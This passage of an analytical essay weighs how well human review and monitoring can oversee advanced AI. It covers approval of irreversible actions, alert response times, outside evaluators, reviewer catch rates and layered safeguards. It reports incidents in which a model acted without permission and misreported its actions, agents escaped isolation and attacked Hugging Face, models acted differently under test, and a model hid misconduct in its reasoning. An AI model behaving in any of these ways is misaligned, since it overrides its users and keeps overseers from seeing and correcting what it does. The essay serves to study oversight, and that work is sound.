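| Investigating alerts | Depends on false alarms | Less of a problem | Activity continues meanwhile | Stronger since July 2026 | Detailed records |
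| Signing off research and code | High for code, low for training runs | Still a problem | Can wait, at a commercial cost | Yes | Limited by what people understand |
| Outside evaluators | Low | Depends on the tests | Weeks | Weak without a law | What the developer shares |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Very low | Extreme | Possibly minutes | Complete | Depends on warning systems |

### Approving irreversible actions

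Limiting approval to irreversible actions greatly reduces the number of actions to review. One person spending 30 seconds on each of 10,000 actions would need about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. If an expert needed an hour to understand each action, the review would take about five years.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions on its wider platform are irreversible. At that rate, only 80 of the 10,000 actions would need approval. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in about 13 hours. A highly capable AI might do a very different mix of work, but reviewing only the irreversible actions would still be practical if their share were several times higher.

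But small actions can together cause harm. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she might as well not have an agent. If she only checks for patterns afterwards, she may find the harm too late. For example, several replies could together reveal a colleague's unpublished results, even though no single email would look important enough to need approval.

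Baum and colleagues propose that she set rules for the agent in advance, including when it must stop and ask her, then inspect its records and revise the rules. This is sensible for routine work, but people may not write very good rules. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance blocked less of an agent's overreach than those who approved each action.

Human review also depends on the agent stopping when the rules require it. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done. A reviewer can't approve an action that the agent never submits, and approval is a much weaker safeguard when the agent's description of the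 action is misleading.

### Investigating alerts

In OpenAI's alert system, automated monitors examine the models' activity in stages and send reviewers only the cases that seem to need a decision. This spares reviewers much of the tedium of reading everything. Real dangers should also be more common among the alerts than in the activity as a whole, which makes reviewers less likely to miss them. Reviewers can also look at full records instead of a single line of code.

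OpenAI has said that, because of false alarms, only alerts from its frontier training can page staff at any hour. It pages people about most other activity only during office hours, and has turned off pages for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A 30-minute response deadline doesn't help if nobody receives the alert until morning.

The response is fairly quick when everything works. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is much faster than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

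But an alert can also take much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to decide. The agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged about ten messages and files a minute, or around 600 an hour. A decision within an hour may come soon enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but not one that finishes in minutes.

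Responders have clearer authority than they did in June, when on-call staff advised that a hacking evaluation could continue despite an alert. They now need a good reason to let activity that triggers an alert continue. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would fix one of the main weaknesses of the current procedure, which lets the activity continue if the responder is asleep or undecided.

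### Signing off research and code

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI increased code output much faster than reviewers could handle. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's code is correct if it passes its tests. Tests can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for.

Senior staff who approve a training run have far fewer decisions to make. After researchers found problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in internal tests, the company didn't release it. This shows that people in this position can stop a model, although the decision was about releasing one that already existed. It is a counterexample to the claim that review of advanced AI will always fail.

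The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly easy case. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of how well it followed people's wishes, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business because users would not have liked the model. We don't know what the same people would do if a very profitable model produced ambiguous results. thezvi would like the board and members of the technical staff to be able to stop a model too, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

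Senior staff also depend on what others tell them. If AI systems do most of the research and write the summaries, an executive's approval may show only that the summary was convincing. OpenAI has warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AI does more of it.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have more time than most reviewers in past cases and less to gain from approving a model. Their main weakness is a lack of authority. METR and Redwood Research could report problems with OpenAI's monitoring, but they had no power to stop its models from running. Amodei's proposal would give that power to a government agency.

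Evaluators may also get their information late or incomplete. METR and Redwood finished their tests on 11 August and published a summary on 22 October. By then OpenAI had expanded the system, and the evaluators had not assessed the changes. OpenAI could also redact information it considered confidential. METR reported that OpenAI had fixed every vulnerability the evaluators found, then corrected this a week later because one fix was still in progress.

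Tests can also mislead evaluators who have full access. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can tell whether they are in a test or in real use, and change their behaviour accordingly. An evaluator may then certify behaviour that the model shows only in tests. Outside evaluators would still have been useful in many of the 2026 incidents, in which developers had missed ordinary mistakes in how they ran their own tests.

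### Nuclear launch decisions

Nuclear launch decisions are very rare, and a president has full authority to refuse a launch. But the president might have to decide within minutes and would depend on warning systems for information. The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft was under similar time pressure and had bad information.

People have sometimes caught a machine's errors. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Like the screeners in Allegheny County, he had an independent reason to doubt the machine.

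Human control of the launch decision is a good policy, but it does not settle how much AI may influence the information that reaches the president. A person who decides based on false warnings has formal control but cannot use it well. The American commitment is stronger in this respect because it also covers actions critical to informing the president.

Past failures of human review are a strong argument against relying on routine approval of code and commands, but a much weaker one against relying on review of rare decisions that can wait for an expert. Even where all the conditions that led to those failures are present, they show only that people will miss some dangers. We also need to know how many dangers there will be and how much harm each could do.

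### What would be harder than in the past?

Reviewers may be unable to judge the work at all. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to train its successor. The reviewers can confirm that the successor scores higher on their tests, but they may have no idea what else the change did. More time wouldn't help much if nobody understood the method. Bainbridge's irony applies here too, but the system being monitored may be doing work that no human has ever done by hand.

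Some advanced work would remain easy to check. A person who could never have found a mathematical proof may be able to verify it with software. But there is no comparable way to verify that a system will behave well in a situation nobody has thought of.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also expect difficulties. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by a large international group of experts, finds that human oversight becomes harder as AI systems become more autonomous and that safeguards remain insufficient for many high-stakes uses.

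An AI might also adapt to what its reviewers notice. Developers train AI models on feedback about their behaviour, whereas the Polish profiling tool didn't change its scores in response to what clerks overlooked. In earlier research, OpenAI found that a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its written reasoning could learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI therefore doesn't lower a model's reward when monitors flag something in training. This should help, but OpenAI reports that its advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. The share of misconduct caught in one model may therefore overstate the share that would be caught in the next.

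Finally, people might not get a chance to learn from the worst failures. Aviation became safer partly because people could study each crash and change the next aircraft. OpenAI similarly expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. If the first serious failure of a safeguard is a catastrophe, the lesson comes too late to prevent it. Smaller failures may give useful warnings first, as happened in 2026, but only if they resemble the large one and someone notices them.

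### What would be easier?

Developers can pause an AI's actions until someone reviews them, which the Patriot crew could not do with an incoming missile. If actions wait by default, as the malicious code did in the GitHub case, a slow reviewer delays the work rather than letting a harmful action through.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a related central system, built for the company's research, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. If the system fails, it denies all requests for output, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The system would be a big improvement on OpenAI's response in July, when responders began to stop an evaluation more than five hours after an alert.

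The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent results on the system's performance or said how often false alerts have stopped a job. Stopping a model also can't undo anything it has already done outside the company.

Reviewers can also be specialists. The clerk's job was to process 1,200 loan refusals a day, whereas a laboratory can employ a few people who know its systems well and give them most of a day for one decision. Expertise doesn't prevent inattention to rare dangers, but it should help someone who has only a few cases to examine.

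Developers can measure these reviewers' catch rate before relying on it, for example by planting errors. Nobody seems to have done this for the Polish clerks or Cigna's doctors. The test needs many examples, because small differences near 100% matter a great deal. For a developer to be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 99% of a certain kind of danger, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 planted examples in a row, or about 3,000 for 99.9%.

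### What happens after ten dangerous attempts?

A good catch rate for one action can be a poor one for many. If a reviewer catches each dangerous attempt with probability c, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − cⁿ

| Catch rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 86% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
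| 89% | 11% | 69% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The first two catch rates come from the testers and the automated checker in Anthropic's experiment. Even the checker would probably fail at least once in ten attempts. To keep the risk over ten attempts to about 1%, a reviewer could miss only one danger in a thousand.

The attempts may not be independent. If all ten are so similar that a reviewer catches either all of them or none, the chance that at least one gets past a reviewer who catches 89% of attempts falls from 69% to 11%. But all ten would succeed whenever the reviewer failed.

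The risk also depends on what the developer does after catching an attempt. It is 69% if the developer blocks each attempt it catches and lets the AI continue. If the developer instead shuts the AI down after the first catch, a dangerous action succeeds only if the reviewer misses the first attempt, which again gives a risk of 11%. Shutting down after the first catch would not have worked as well in the Hugging Face case, where hundreds of agents were acting at once.

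A second reviewer helps a lot if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 11% of dangerous actions, independently of the other, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous actions gets through falls from 69% to about 11%. If they miss exactly the same actions, it stays at 69%.

A second reviewer's value depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses they would catch. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the checker's misses, so adding them would have reduced the risk over ten attempts from 69% to about 67%. Two engineers with the same training and the same summary may also overlook the same problem. Someone with different expertise or a separate source of information could add more, even if they caught a smaller share of problems overall.

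### Does it matter who gets the blame?

Naming a human approver could make developers less careful, because a company that expects the blame to fall on the engineer who clicked "approve" has less reason to spend money on a safer system. This resembles Green's complaint that governments use human oversight to make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. The worry is plausible, but there is little evidence that AI companies have behaved this way. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic took most of the blame and promised to change their systems.

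Blaming the right party for an ordinary accident can get victims compensated and encourage more care next time, but after a catastrophe it might do neither. If an AI helped cause a nuclear war, no company could pay for the harm, and there might be no working court to order it to. thezvi similarly distinguishes accidents that OpenAI could afford to pay for from damage without a clear limit. Governments therefore have a stronger case for requiring safeguards in advance when the possible damage exceeds what the company could repay.

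Baum and colleagues think instead that whoever sets an agent's rules should answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. This seems fair to a laboratory's leaders, who choose which systems to run and which safeguards to build, but it would be unfair to an on-call engineer who has 30 minutes to assess an alert about a system that someone else designed. Giving that engineer a title such as "responsible overseer" wouldn't give them the opportunity to take precautions, and could create a moral crumple zone.

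### Is review good enough as one layer among several?

The best reply to these worries is that human review doesn't have to work by itself. OpenAI combines it with isolated computer environments, monitoring, training meant to make models behave as intended, and other controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states, "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us". On this view, a reviewer who stops half of the dangers that the other layers miss is worth having.

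The September incident supports this defence. The isolation failed, but the monitors detected the problem, a person investigated within minutes, and OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models while it strengthened the isolation.

In July, several layers of safeguards failed in the same incident. Agents escaped their isolated environment during evaluations that OpenAI ran without turning on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. Staff had also let a hacking evaluation continue after an earlier alert.

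Three layers that each stop 90% of dangerous actions would let through one in 1,000 if they failed independently, but one in ten if they all failed on the same actions. Relying on several layers therefore requires evidence about how often they fail together. A developer could collect the dangerous test cases that its automated monitors miss and measure how many human reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 5%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the human layer would add very little. Such a layer would also be hard to keep. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi predicts that competing companies will tend to remove people who no longer contribute.

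The defence also needs evidence that alerts lead to action in time. Unannounced drills could show how quickly staff respond at night, and whether they stop a valuable training run when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but it has not published their detection rates. Independent evaluators would have to repeat the measurements for each new model, because a result for a less capable model may not hold for a more capable one.

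Developers could present this evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. According to Raj, OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. But the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

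OpenAI accepts the need for measurement in the related area of alignment, writing in *How we measure alignment* (2026), "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." It has also proposed that the first safety check shared by AI developers should examine how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't yet specify how a developer would pass. A useful test would have to set a minimum catch rate for the people and monitors working together, and require the developer to stop if their catch rate fell below it.
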